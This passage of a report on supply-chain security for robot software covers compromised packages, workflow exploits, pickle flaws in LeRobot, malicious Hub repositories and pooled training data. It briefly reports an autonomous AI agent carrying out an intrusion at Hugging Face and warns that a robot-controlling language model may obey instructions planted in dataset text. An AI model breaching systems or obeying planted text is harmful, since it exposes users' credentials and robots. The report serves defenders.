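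The new packages also don't reach every machine. In June 2025 the official ROS container images still held the expired key, and the team had to rebuild them. The packages don't cover the snapshots server, whose separate key expired at about the same time. One user reported in a reply to the *ROS signing key migration guide* that many automated jobs had been failing for nearly a week.

These outages can also weaken security, because people under pressure will try any command that makes the error go away. In the 2023 thread, a user stuck installing ROS recommended downloading whichever key APT's error message named. This worked, presumably because the message named the real ROS key. But if an attacker had replaced the repository and signed it with their own key, the message would have named that key, and anyone following the advice would have set up their robot to trust it.

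### Credentials for the robot's own network

Package signatures protect software only until someone installs it. Once installed, the programs on a robot exchange messages over named channels called topics, such as one for objects detected by the camera and another for speed commands. Secure ROS 2 (SROS 2) is an optional set of tools for protecting these messages. The robot's owner uses it to create credentials for each program: a private key, a certificate that confirms the program's identity, and a list of the topics it may use. Programs without valid credentials can't join the protected network, and those that join can encrypt their messages.

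Stolen credentials work as well as the originals. According to Xia and colleagues, a program that receives a message on a topic also can't identify which member of the network sent it. Leaked credentials are difficult to withdraw. The owner can either wait for them to expire, on a date fixed when they were created, or replace the security files on every machine and restart the programs.

Sakib, Romano Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, tested what happens when the software that creates the credentials is malicious. They took the role of an outside distributor and made a tampered build of ROS 2's security tools. A victim who installs it can set up a protected network in the usual way, but the new credentials leak to the attacker, who can then join the network as a legitimate member.

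The researchers tried this on a QCar2, a small autonomous car made by Quanser. The car ran the Humble release of ROS 2 with SROS 2 switched on, and used a depth camera to follow a route with four stop signs. Once they had joined its network, the researchers sent forged messages, none of which caused an authentication failure. With forged control messages, they made the car brake, accelerate and stay at high speed, or turn in continuous loops. With forged perception messages, they made it register a stop sign that wasn't there or miss one that was.

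The forged perception messages may be harder to investigate. A car that brakes for a non-existent stop sign is reacting correctly to the message it received, so an engineer might spend days on the camera or the sign detector before suspecting the network. Sakib and colleagues recommend stronger checks on the software supply chain and, while the robot is running, checks on whether messages make sense. For example, the car could reject a command to accelerate when its own planner has just issued a stop command.

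The paper gives the experiment's outcomes without success rates. The car's own programs normally keep sending genuine messages on the same topics, so it would be useful to know how often the forged ones overrode them. The researchers tested only one car, but they say the attack applies to any robot that uses SROS 2 over the same kind of messaging system. This is likely, since the fault is in the tampered tools and not in the car. The attack captures only credentials that the victim creates after installing the tampered tools, and the attacker still needs access to the robot's network. Most importantly, the victim has to install an unofficial build.

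### Would anyone install an unofficial build?

People who care enough about security to set up SROS 2 seem unlikely to get it from a stranger if they are installing that package on its own, because the official version is easy to get. But people often get robot software in other ways. Even the official instructions for the 2025 key package have new users download a single file from GitHub and install it directly. The file comes from ROS's own account over an encrypted connection, so installing it this way is not reckless, but the signed list of checksums on the ROS server doesn't protect that download.

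The people who planned security for ROS 2 expected robots to run software from outsiders. In *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, a draft begun two months before the build farm announcement, Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) warn that third-party components may be malicious or compromised during distribution. They score the threat of an attacker installing a malicious component at 14 out of 15. Their advice includes signing compiled components, but also auditing the source code and giving each component as few privileges as possible.

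The survey in *Seeing is Not Believing* indicates how much ROS software people get from unofficial sources. It covered 4,429 ROS-related container images, which are ready-made software packages with ROS and everything it needs already installed. People and automated systems had downloaded these images 74.7 million times. The main verified publishers, including ROS itself and MoveIt, accounted for 89.8% of the downloads. The other 10.2%, or 7.6 million, went to roughly 4,400 images from everyone else, an average of about 1,700 each. The survey also counted 5,322 GitHub repositories under 3,636 owners, with only 76 marked as official.

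Container images make the tampered build in the QCar2 experiment much more plausible. Whoever makes an image installs its packages, so any checks APT runs happen on that person's computer. A user who downloads the finished image gets the security tools with everything else and may never think about where they came from.

These figures show that an attacker with a tampered build would have an ordinary way to distribute it. The researchers say the figures don't show that any of the images are malicious. The figures also don't show how many people use the images, because an automated test system may download the same one hundreds of times, and many probably never run on a physical robot. The paper also demonstrates that encrypting data sent between robot programs does not help when installed software alters the data before encryption.

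Avoiding unofficial builds is still sensible, but it only helps if the official ones have not been tampered with. In 2019 an intruder could have published a tampered version of any package for the original ROS under the official signature. Users who installed only official packages would have received it with their next update.

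## Attacks through pull requests and earned trust: Ultralytics and XZ Utils

An attacker can get malicious code into an official release without breaking into a build server. In December 2024, someone got malicious code into releases from Ultralytics, a company whose object detectors are common in robot vision, by opening pull requests that no maintainer needed to accept. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor, discovered eight months earlier, contributed to the project for over two years before planting it.

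### Ultralytics: nobody had to accept the pull request

Ultralytics makes the YOLO detectors, which find and label objects in camera images. A robot might use one to locate a cup or notice a pedestrian. People install them as a Python package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software. Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, put the package's downloads at about 68 million.

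Ultralytics automated many chores with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts (workflows) when something happens in its repository. One workflow tidied the formatting of incoming pull requests. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets, such as publishing passwords and tokens, from workflows that handle a stranger's pull request. But Ultralytics triggered this one with pull_request_target, which is meant for jobs like labelling strangers' pull requests and gives the workflow the project's own privileges. The workflow also inserted text written by the submitter into a command, so a stranger could run their own code with those privileges.

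According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, the security researcher Adnan Khan had already reported a flaw of this type to the project on 14 August 2024. Ultralytics fixed it the same day but accidentally reintroduced it ten days later.

On 4 December an account named openimbot opened two pull requests, the first at 19:33 UTC. The workflow ran the attacker's code, which stole several tokens and altered the project's cache, a store of downloaded files that workflows reuse. The release workflow later used the altered files to build the package. At 20:51, version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI, containing a cryptocurrency miner.

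So the attacker didn't have to fool a reviewer, and a maintainer who read both pull requests the next morning would have been too late. Ultralytics had a rule that only its founder, Glenn Jocher, could start a release, but the rule was a line in the workflow file. Woodruff found that the attacker had removed that line, probably through the project's bot account.

Mining uses a lot of processing power, so users soon noticed. Within three hours, someone reported that Google had blocked their account on Colab, its online programming service, for mining. The next morning, another user pointed out that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. PyPI stopped offering 8.3.41 at 09:15, but at 12:46 Jocher himself started the release of 8.3.42, which also contained the miner. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) explains that the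 miner entered both versions through the altered cache.

Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions without using GitHub. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), Ultralytics had switched to short-lived publishing credentials but had never revoked an older, permanent token. The attacker used that token to upload the new versions directly to PyPI.

| Version | Published (UTC) | Time on PyPI | How it got there |
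|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Project's release workflow, altered cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Project's release workflow, altered cache |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Old publishing token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Old publishing token |

PyPI offered at least one malicious version for a total of about 22 hours. The OSV advisory *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, probably because it counts every version between 8.3.41 and the fix. PyPI names only the four versions in the table.

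According to the project's advisory, the malicious code downloaded and started the miner when a program created a YOLO model. On a robot, that would typically happen when the vision software starts, and the miner would take processor time from it. Neither PyPI nor Snyk mentions an affected robot. Woodruff thought everyone had been lucky that the attacker chose something so easy to notice and fairly harmless. Somebody with the same access could have made the detector ignore certain objects, without the heavy processor use that can reveal a miner.

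Jocher described the attack as sophisticated. Woodruff disagreed, because the attacker had used a ready-made script against a type of weakness that had been publicly known since at least 2021. Woodruff's view is more worrying for small projects, because it implies that the attack took little skill.

### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux computer, including the Ubuntu machines that run most ROS robots. For years Lasse Collin maintained it mostly alone, as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in a first patch, and then many useful ones.

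In the spring of 2022, accounts with almost no other history began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many people who have studied the messages suspect that the complainers and Jia Tan were working together, but nobody has proved it. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

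Jia Tan added the backdoor in version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, and improved it in 5.6.1. The hidden program was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. These looked normal because compression software is tested on odd and damaged files. The script that unpacked the program and built it into the library was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download and compile. These archives usually contain some generated build scripts that are missing from the repository, so one more difference was easy to overlook. On affected computers, anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands through SSH, the standard remote login service, without an account.

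Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring something else. He noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were using too much processing power and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered strange memory errors from earlier database tests. He traced both to the XZ library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, almost five weeks after the release of version 5.6.0.

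By then the backdoored versions were in test editions of Debian and Fedora. They had also entered the development area for Ubuntu 24.04, the system ROS 2 Jazzy would run on after its release that May. Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, recompiled every package built since the bad version arrived and delayed its test release by a week. If Freund had not found the backdoor, it could well have reached Jazzy robots with Intel or AMD processors. Robots built on a Raspberry Pi or other hardware with Arm processors would not have been affected, because the attacker's script did not target those processors.

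### tj-actions: a problem that reached a ROS repository

Workflows often use ready-made components, called actions, from other people's repositories. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a pull request changes. Projects usually choose an action's version by its tag, a label such as "v45", but whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code.

On 14 March 2025 an attacker did this to all 361 tagged versions, according to Esler's *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (2025), published the next day. The new code searched the memory of the machine running the workflow for secrets and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) reports that 23,000 repositories used the component. Nesbitt traces the attack to November 2024, when a malicious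 pull request to a Java tool called spotbugs stole a maintainer's token. The spotbugs workflow had the same trigger as the Ultralytics workflow. The token also gave access to a second project, whose component tj-actions used.

A member of the ROS infrastructure team warned the community that Friday night in a forum post titled *Notice*. Another developer replied that rosidl still seemed to use the component. rosidl is the ROS 2 repository that turns message definitions into code, so nearly every ROS 2 program depends on it. The team already knew, and had turned off GitHub Actions for rosidl until the core developers could replace the workflow. The repository had no secrets to steal, which the team member called fortunate.

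Luck was probably not the only reason. Maintainers release core ROS packages from their own computers, so a repository like rosidl has little need for a publishing token. However, the maintainer's computer holds one instead.

The attack also affected iceoryx2, a library for passing data quickly between programs. Some ROS 2 systems use its predecessor. The Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse iceoryx] Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* lists 16 workflow runs that its security team checked without finding a leak. But all 16 ran between 10 and 13 March, before the attacker moved the tags, so the result is not very reassuring. The team warned that it might have missed something.

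### Comparable attacks in 2026

These attacks have become much more frequent. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) lists six incidents since late 2024 that ended with malicious packages on PyPI, and five of them happened between March and May 2026. In one, a two-day-old account left a comment on an old pull request to elementary-data, a data-monitoring tool. A workflow ran the comment as a command, and ten minutes later a package that stole passwords was on PyPI. Another victim was LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Larson's *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (2026) counts 119,000 downloads of its compromised versions before PyPI blocked them.

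None of the packages on Nesbitt's list is robotics software. The closest is lightning, a general library for training neural networks that some robot-learning projects use. There appears to be no confirmed case from 2026 of such an attack reaching a robotics package. This is limited evidence of safety, because attackers now search for vulnerable workflows in bulk. One group opened hundreds of pull requests in March and April, and a small robotics project could have been among the targets without anybody reporting it.

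Attackers also take over the accounts of contributors who are already trusted, which is much quicker than building trust as Jia Tan did. In July 2026, malicious code entered a cryptocurrency library through the account of a developer with a long record of contributions. The Hacker News' *Injective Labs GitHub Compromise Pushes Wallet-Key-Stealing npm Packages* (2026) reports that the project's own release workflow then published the code, using short-lived credentials.

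### What the defences cost a small project

The easiest defence is to keep secrets away from workflows that handle strangers' submissions. It would have stopped the Ultralytics attack at the start. For most projects this means replacing pull_request_target with the ordinary pull_request trigger, which takes a few minutes. Workflows can then no longer correct a newcomer's formatting, so a maintainer has to ask the newcomer to fix it. Nesbitt found about 7,000 repositories behind PyPI packages that still used the risky triggers, though not all of them are exploitable. Woodruff's free checker, zizmor, finds such mistakes and takes about four lines to add to a project. It had flagged the faulty line in elementary-data three weeks before the attack on that project.

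A release workflow should also ignore the cache and download everything again. This slows releases, which could be annoying for a large C++ robotics package, but it doesn't slow other builds.

Projects can guard against attacks like the one on tj-actions by pinning each component, which means naming the exact code by its fingerprint instead of a movable tag. Among PyPI projects that use other people's components, 91% leave at least one unpinned. Pinning a component once is easy, but it then receives no security fixes until somebody updates it. A bot can propose the updates, but it does so by opening pull requests, and ROS maintainers already have too many of those. Pinning also fails if the component downloads further code when it runs. For small jobs, the ROS infrastructure member suggested a simpler option, writing the few lines oneself. A maintainer can read those lines, and nobody else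 can suddenly change them.

Short-lived publishing credentials help protect against token theft. Under PyPI's version, called trusted publishing, a project registers its release workflow once, and PyPI then gives that workflow a temporary token for each release. About 22% of the roughly 56,000 repositories that use PyPI's standard publishing component have switched to trusted publishing. Most of the others keep a permanent token in GitHub. According to PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), attackers stole some of these tokens in 2025, though they don't seem to have used them on PyPI.

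Trusted publishing is free and probably worth an hour of a volunteer's time, as long as they also delete the old token, which Ultralytics forgot to do. But it doesn't work on every platform, and snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* argues against shaming maintainers whose current method is already secure. Trusted publishing also can't help when the attacker controls the release workflow. In May 2026, attackers got into the release workflow of mistralai, a library for using Mistral's language models, and took the temporary token from the machine's memory.

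Requiring two people to approve a release would help there, if the workflow could not start until both had approved. The Open Source Security Foundation also recommends mandatory peer review for security-sensitive changes, in guidance posted to an Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026). At Ultralytics, a second person might have stopped version 8.3.41 by asking why the bot was making a release. They would probably have approved 8.3.42, because the founder had started it and the public source looked clean. The attacker uploaded the last two versions directly to PyPI, so an approval step on GitHub would not have applied to them.

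For a volunteer project, two-person approval is the most burdensome of these measures, because releases have to wait whenever the second person is away. XZ Utils had only one maintainer for a long time, and a rule requiring a second approver would have given Collin another reason to promote Jia Tan.

Even with the rule in place, the two people would have been Jia Tan and Collin. Collin was tired and, after Jia Tan's two years of solid work, had good reason to trust a colleague. He would have seen test files that no human can read and that a compression project plausibly needs. He would not have seen the script that activated them, because it was never in a pull request. Under ros2_control's rule for active maintainers, Jia Tan would have needed just one approval, and under rosdistro's rule on version updates, nobody would have had to read the code. If the accounts that pressured Collin did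 belong to the same group, that group could probably also have supplied a friendly second reviewer.

Building releases from the public source would have been more effective against the XZ backdoor. The test files would have stayed inert, since the script that unpacked them was missing from the repository. Jia Tan could have added the script to the repository, but then anyone reading it might have noticed. Building from the repository takes almost no extra work for a Python project, because a workflow can build the package from a tagged version. For older C projects like XZ Utils, it would require everyone who compiles them to install extra tools. ROS already builds releases roughly this way, apart from the patches that bloom can add.

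The public source also has to be readable. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI advised projects not to let contributors add binary or other opaque files, and gave XZ as the reason. A web library can follow this advice fairly easily, but robotics projects would find it much harder because their repositories often contain 3D shapes of robot parts and recordings of sensor data for tests. A maintainer could ask for a script that generates the file, but that wouldn't work for a recording such as a laser scan of a real corridor.

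## Model files that can run code: LeRobot and the Hugging Face Hub

A policy's checkpoint is as unreadable as a laser scan. It can also be more dangerous to open, because files in the traditional format for trained models can run code on the computer that loads them.

### Instructions inside a file

Python programmers often save their work with pickle, a format built into the language. A Python object can be almost anything, such as a half-trained network together with its settings and training history, so pickle stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. An instruction can import a function from any installed library and call it. That function might just create an empty array, but in a malicious file it might run system commands during loading, before the user has tried the model. The commands have the same access as the user, which on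 a robotics computer may include the motors.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for PyTorch model weights and advises people to load pickle files only from users and organisations they trust. PyTorch has since become stricter, and from version 2.6, released in January 2025, it refuses by default to call functions outside an approved list when it loads a file. This protects people who open checkpoints through PyTorch, but not people whose software calls pickle directly.

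Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with an index that gives the name, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no way to encode a function call, so an attacker can't use one to run code when the file is loaded. The loading program just copies the numbers into memory, though a bug in that program could still cause problems.

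A working policy needs more than its weights, though. Hugging Face's *pi0* repository holds a well-known vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The repository contains a 14 GB safetensors file, a configuration file, and small files for the steps before and after the network runs. The file for the last step, which converts the network's output back into units the robot uses, is only 574 bytes.

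Hugging Face's *Adding a Policy* warns that a mismatch in these conversion settings produces no error and can "silently wreck results". The warning is about honest mistakes, which the company calls the most common obstacle to reproducing a result. But somebody could also create a mismatch on purpose without changing the weights, and a real arm might then move too far or to the wrong place.

Safetensors also doesn't cover any Python code that comes with a model, or harmful behaviour that somebody has trained into the weights.

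### The flaw in LeRobot's policy server

LeRobot saves its checkpoints as safetensors, but it used pickle for messages between computers. Large policies need a powerful graphics card, which a robot often lacks. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* therefore explains how to run the policy on one machine, the policy server, and control the robot from another, the robot client. The client sends camera images and receives actions in batches, 50 at a time by default, so the arm can keep moving while the server computes the next batch. *Async Inference*, from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this arrangement for slow VLAs such as pi0.

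The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, was that both programs unpickled whatever they received. According to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the connection had no encryption and no check on who was at the other end. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run their own code on it. Because the client unpickled the server's replies, a malicious server could also take over the computer that controls the robot. The flaw affected every LeRobot version up to 0.5.1.

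In Hugging Face's example commands, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, which keeps outsiders out. But the people who most need this feature are those who rent a graphics card or use one in another room, and they have to open the server to a network. A university network may have thousands of other users.

The flaw scores 9.3 out of 10 on the current severity scale. Some reports give 9.8, which is its score on the older version of the scale, according to *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the MITRE record. CISA found that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, and that working example code was public. It recorded no real attacks.

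The Hacker News (2026) reports that LeRobot's developers first heard of the problem in December 2025 and that their technical lead replied in January. The details became public on 27 February. The security company VulnCheck published the official entry on 23 April and credited the researcher Valentin Lobstein with the discovery. There was still no fixed version at that point, but the developers planned to fix the problem in version 0.6.0.

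It is hard to tell whether LeRobot's developers fixed this flaw. Version 0.6.0 came out on 7 July 2026 and 0.7.0 on 5 November. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announces new policies, benchmarks and "hundreds of bug fixes" but doesn't mention the flaw, and neither does the package page for 0.7.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, still listed the affected versions as those through 0.5.1 when it was last modified on 16 July. That could mean that 0.6.0 contained the fix or that nobody had checked it. In August the guide to the policy server had no security warning. Anyone who runs a policy server should probably read the relevant code or ask the developers before relying on an upgrade, and keep the server off shared networks in the meantime.

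LeRobot's own developers introduced this flaw through a design mistake. They probably chose pickle because it can send almost any Python object with very little code. An attacker could have exploited the flaw without contributing anything to the project. But the developers made the same assumption as people who download a stranger's checkpoint, that incoming data cannot run code.

NVIDIA's developers made a similar mistake in Isaac GR00T, its software for humanoid robot policies. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker without a password run code with full administrator rights. NVIDIA issued an update. These are only two cases, but both projects are prominent, and the mistake is natural for people who usually work on a lab network where every other machine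 belongs to a colleague.

Even if the policy server stopped using pickle, a stranger could still choose which checkpoint it loads unless the server checked who was connecting. The server starts without a model, and the first client to connect tells it which one to load. Strands Robots, a robotics toolkit whose security reports go to Amazon's cloud division, also lets one machine ask another to load a model. According to Strands Labs' *Security considerations*, the toolkit accepts such requests only for models from approved organisations, which by default are NVIDIA, Hugging Face and LeRobot.

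### What runs when LeRobot loads a contribution

An ordinary LeRobot policy on the Hub contains no program. Its configuration file names a type of policy, and LeRobot runs the code it already has for that type. So it matters more how that code gets onto the user's computer.

A researcher with a new type of policy can submit the code to LeRobot in a pull request. Reviewers then look for tests, a published checkpoint and at least one benchmark result that others can reproduce. The researcher can instead publish the policy as a plug-in, a separate Python package under their own account, without a pull request. Hugging Face says this is usually the right way to start, which is reasonable for experimental work that may change every week. But a plug-in's users may be running code that only its author has read.

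Hardware plug-ins work in much the same way. Hugging Face says on LeRobot's package page that the library imports any installed package whose name begins with "lerobot_robot_", "lerobot_teleoperator_" or "lerobot_camera_". Importing a package runs code in it, presumably even if the user is working with a different robot. The prefix makes a package look like part of LeRobot, but somebody could register the obvious name for a popular new arm before its manufacturer does. According to a notice on the same page, PyPI distributes packages but does not audit them.

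Simulation environments are the most explicit case of LeRobot running strangers' code. Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* describes EnvHub, a feature that lets anyone publish a simulated robot and task. Each environment is a Python file that LeRobot downloads and runs. It does this only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's technical reference, *Environments*.

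Hugging Face also advises users to read the file first, specify the exact version they read, check the list of required packages, and run untrusted code in a container or virtual machine. This is good advice, but it conflicts with the feature's main attraction, which is finding and running an environment within seconds. The guide's quick-start example switches the option on without specifying a version. A user who copies the example may read a harmless file and later run a different one, much as projects using tj-actions received new code under an old tag.

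Strands Labs is more cautious about LeRobot policies than LeRobot is. Some policies need code from their repository, so Strands Robots treats its whole LeRobot loader as a way to run remote code and blocks it until the user opts in. Strands Labs acknowledges that many LeRobot policies never need this permission. Once granted, the permission covers every model the running program loads, so Strands Labs recommends granting it for a single command. Some people will surely put it in their startup settings instead and forget about it.

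Datasets need no such switch because LeRobot stores them as Parquet tables and as MP4 videos or images, none of which is meant to carry a program. These formats don't guarantee that the recordings are genuine, and any software that processes a stranger's file can contain a flaw. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing systems.

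Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion. The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets. Such tampering would have been far worse for people who download policies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed.

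Plain text may also be a risk on some robots. Strands Robots lets a language model give commands to a robot, and Strands Labs warns that the model may treat text it reads, such as a dataset's description or a checkpoint's page on the Hub, as instructions. The company's main defence is to withhold tools the task doesn't need, so that misleading text can't make the model move the arm when the task doesn't require it.

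### A consent check that did not always run

A switch like trust_remote_code protects users only if the software checks it every time before running a stranger's code. Security researchers found that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, did not always do this. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that a malicious model repository could run code on any machine that loaded it, without the user's consent. Zafran, the security company that published the findings in July 2026, estimates that Diffusers is installed about 200,000 times a day.

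GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) explains that Diffusers can load custom code from a model repository when the user names a Python file in the repository or when the repository's configuration file names a custom class. In both cases, Diffusers should stop with an error unless the user has switched on trust_remote_code.

The developers had put the check in the function that downloads a model, not at the point where the library loads the custom code, so code loaded without going through that function was not checked. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), this left three ways around the check, even for users who had explicitly refused consent. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

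A related flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), arose because Diffusers checked the repository before loading from it in a separate step. If the contents changed in between, the user's computer ran a version that had not been checked. An attacker has to time the change to fall between the two steps, which helps explain the lower score of 7.5. Pinning the repository to an exact version should prevent this.

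LeRobot's Diffusion policy also uses the Diffusers library, but the example in LeRobot's guide imports only a scheduler, which controls the steps of the calculation, and not the function with the faulty check. People who used Diffusers only through that policy were therefore probably not exposed. The flaws are still relevant to LeRobot because its simulation environments depend on the same kind of switch, and users can't see from outside whether the check is in the right place.

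### A popular fake

On 7 May 2026, one of the most popular repositories on the Hub contained malware. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. It included a Python script that downloaded a program for stealing passwords and other data from Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository.

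Safetensors would have made no difference, because the malicious code was in a separate script that users ran themselves. People are used to doing this because many legitimate models come with a setup script and instructions to run it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that within 18 hours the fake had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and was first on the Hub's list of trending models. By comparison, LeRobot's copy of pi0 had 299 likes about eight months after its first upload. OpenAI has a far larger audience than any robotics project, but someone choosing models by likes would have had no reason to suspect the fake.

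The download count was useless as a sign of safety. HiddenLayer thought it was probably inflated, which would mean an attacker can manufacture popularity in less than a day. If the downloads were real, a great many people fetched malware, and the rising count probably led others to do the same.

Real popularity doesn't guarantee much either. LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub when the flaw in its policy server was officially recorded, but the people who gave those stars had little reason to inspect its network code. Someone in a large audience may eventually report a fake, but too late for people who download it in the first 18 hours.

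Checking who published a repository takes a few seconds and would have worked better here, since the fake came from an account called Open-OSS, not OpenAI. This check is less reliable in robotics, where people often adapt and republish each other's models. For example, the Allen Institute for AI created the policy MolmoAct2, but the version for LeRobot's low-cost arms is in LeRobot's account. That version is legitimate, and Hugging Face links it to the institute in its announcement. But a stranger could publish another "LeRobot version" of a famous policy, and the unfamiliar account name wouldn't look odd.

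### What the Hub's scanners can find

The Hub scans uploaded files and shows the result beside each one. For pickle files, it also lists the functions and libraries that the file would import. A knowledgeable user can spot a suspicious file from this list, because a file of weights shouldn't need to import a tool for running system commands.

Scanners can miss malicious pickle files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that the Hub's pickle scanner had not flagged hidden code in two models. The files were deliberately broken, which made the scanner stop with an error. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the damage.

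A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions will miss any that aren't on the list, and Python libraries contain a huge number of them. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a tool that instead uses a list of permitted imports and treats everything else as suspect. This causes false alarms about harmless files that use unusual imports. The company is expanding the list to reduce these, but it still recommends avoiding pickle altogether in favour of formats such as safetensors. This is realistic for robot policies, since LeRobot already saves weights in safetensors.

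The fake OpenAI repository was a different kind of failure, because its malware was in an ordinary script. Whatever scanning the Hub did, the repository stayed available long enough to reach first place. A short script that downloads another program can be hard to judge automatically, because many legitimate installation scripts do the same. The harmful program itself may be on another server, where the Hub can't scan it.

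In September 2025 the Hub showed the label "Safe" next to the files in LeRobot's pi0 repository, including the 14 GB of weights and the description page. The label means that the scanners found no malicious code in the file. On a robotics page it is easy to misread as a claim about physical safety, which a malware scanner can't test. Nobody at the Hub has tested whether an arm running those weights will stay clear of a person's hand.

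As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a malicious Hub repository aimed specifically at robotics users. This is most likely because attackers who steal passwords want as many victims as possible, and a fake OpenAI model attracts far more people than a fake gripper policy. Robotics developers also use the Hub for language and vision models, so they can fall for the general fakes too. A malicious policy might also go unreported because its users could blame the camera first, as with the forged messages on the QCar2.

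## Pooled demonstrations: training on recordings from strangers

A dataset can pass every malware scan on the Hub and still teach a robot to do the wrong thing, because the harm is in what the recordings show. This problem matters mainly because developers train robots on other people's recordings. Robot data is scarce and slow to collect, so they combine recordings from hundreds of people and train one policy on all of them.

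### What went into SmolVLA

SmolVLA is a VLA small enough to train on a single graphics card. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues pretrained it on 481 datasets that LeRobot users had uploaded to the Hub (*SmolVLA*, 2025). Pretraining is the broad first stage of training, before anyone adapts the policy to a particular task. The datasets contain about 22,900 episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. All the recordings came from the SO-100, a 3D-printable arm that costs roughly €225.

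Training on strangers' recordings raised SmolVLA's average score across three tasks on a real arm from 51.7% to 78.3%. The improvement came from stacking and sorting cubes, while the score for putting a cube in a box fell from 80% to 75%. A safeguard that drove contributors away would therefore reduce performance.

Shukor and colleagues chose datasets by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. Many task descriptions in these datasets were useless, such as "Hold", "Up" or an unfilled placeholder, so the team used a vision-language model to generate a short new description from sample frames of each dataset. Camera names were also inconsistent ("laptop" could mean a view from above, from the side or from the wrist), so the team matched each camera to its actual position by hand.

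Somebody therefore probably looked at every dataset at least briefly. But the paper describes no check for malicious recordings, and a person sorting out camera angles needs to see only a frame or two. The published list includes ten datasets with names ending in "anomaly" and six with names ending in "error", so a name that suggests faulty behaviour did not keep a dataset out. These may well be deliberate recordings of mistakes, which can be useful for training.

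### Larger pools and their admission rules

According to Hugging Face, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format by September 2025. Anyone with an account can add another, so the main screening happens later, when a developer chooses which datasets to train on.

One of the largest such selections from 2026 appears to be the one behind the policy MolmoAct2. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, combined 1,222 community datasets from 377 users, with 38,059 episodes and about 184 hours of recordings. A dataset had to meet four conditions:

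1. Its files were complete and uncorrupted.
2. It did not look like a recording of somebody testing a policy.
3. Its licence and software version were suitable.
4. Its average score from an automatic quality measure, based on three sampled episodes, was above a threshold taken from datasets that people had audited.

Only the last condition concerns what the robot does. The average dataset has 31 episodes, so three samples cover about a tenth of it. If somebody hid five bad episodes in a dataset of 50, a random sample of three would miss them all about 72% of the time. A bad episode could also score well if the robot moved competently.

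*PDRVLA* (2026) lists another community collection of similar size, with 791 datasets from 235 contributors, covering 46 kinds of robot. It has fewer datasets than the MolmoAct2 selection but more video frames, about 26 million compared with 19.8 million.

Research labs also pool recordings, and they know much more about where the data comes from. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combines 60 existing datasets from 34 labs, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot. The paper explains how the data was converted to a common format and mentions no security checks. But each dataset came from a known lab, and several labs had already trained and tested policies on their own recordings. A lab that depends on its data has a good chance of noticing serious problems in it.

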